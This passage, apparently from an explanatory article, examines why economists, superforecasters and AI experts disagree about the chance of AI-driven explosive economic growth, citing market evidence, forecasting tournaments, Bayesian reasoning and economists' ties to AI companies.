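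Government deficits, inflation and central banks can easily move long-term yields by a third of a point. Fear of AI could also push yields down, if workers who expect to lose their jobs save more. Interest rates are therefore good evidence against near-certainty of an explosion, but they aren't precise enough to separate a zero chance from a 10 percent chance.

Judging by stock prices, investors seem more optimistic. Econbrowser puts technology companies at between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and reports that the biggest data center operators plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026. Investors could earn an adequate return without explosive economic growth. If the equipment loses 30 percent of its value each year and investors want a 10 percent return, an extra $500 billion has to earn about $200 billion a year. That is less than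 1 percent of American output, and some of it could come from customers who used to buy from other companies.

### Why the two sides have not converged

Long discussion has not narrowed the gap. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the superforecasters' median answer was 5 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. The participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. Afterward, the experts' median was still 25 percent, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent.

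The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize the opposing arguments to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

According to Asterisk, people mostly keep the beliefs they started with because the arguments are weak. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it gives neither side much reason to change its view.

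Under the rules of probability, two people can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose a new piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. A person who thought explosive growth had a 5 percent chance should move to about 9.5 percent, and a person who thought it had a 25 percent chance should move to 40. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to about 30. For the first person to reach even odds, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't.

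This account seems right, but it doesn't explain why the starting beliefs differ. Experience with past technologies probably explains much of the difference. Electricity and computers took decades to spread. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle points out that broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. She also objects that economists mostly study how AI could raise production and seldom ask what people would want the extra production for.

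Because every earlier technology left people with many essential tasks, these precedents are a good guide to AI that does the same but a poor guide to AI that can do everything. Forecasters who think full automation is unlikely will therefore rely on them, while those who expect it will consider them nearly irrelevant.

Different time horizons explain only part of the disagreement. Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, while Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth run to 2100, so the two are partly compatible. But in the 2022 tournament, everyone had the same deadline of 2100, and a fivefold difference remained. In the 2025–2026 survey, moving the date from the late 2020s to the late 2040s raised the economists' forecast for rapid progress by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 points for the AI experts.

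The AI experts' higher forecasts might reflect better knowledge of the technology. Krugman, in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, writes that economists in general know too little about AI to make an informed judgment, and that technologists aren't great at economics. People at AI companies see new models before the public does. But people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to work on it, and people who know what a model can do don't necessarily know how a hospital would reorganize around it. The survey can't separate these explanations, and Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between groups.

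### Economists who work with AI companies

Economists and AI insiders are also becoming harder to tell apart. By July 2026, Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia and working at Anthropic, and Cunningham was a researcher at METR. Jones also works at Anthropic, and Besiroglu runs Mechanize. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July letter, according to Fortune (2026). Karger and colleagues received their funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on AI risk.

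These ties are relevant to readers, but they don't predict an economist's conclusions. Anthropic hired Jones after he argued that bottlenecks would probably make the acceleration slow. Korinek published the 18 percent scenario alongside others in which growth stays near 2 percent.

The ties matter most where outsiders can't repeat the work. Anyone can run the 2026 scenario model, but some of its starting values come from records of Claude use, and other economists can see only what Anthropic chooses to release of those records.
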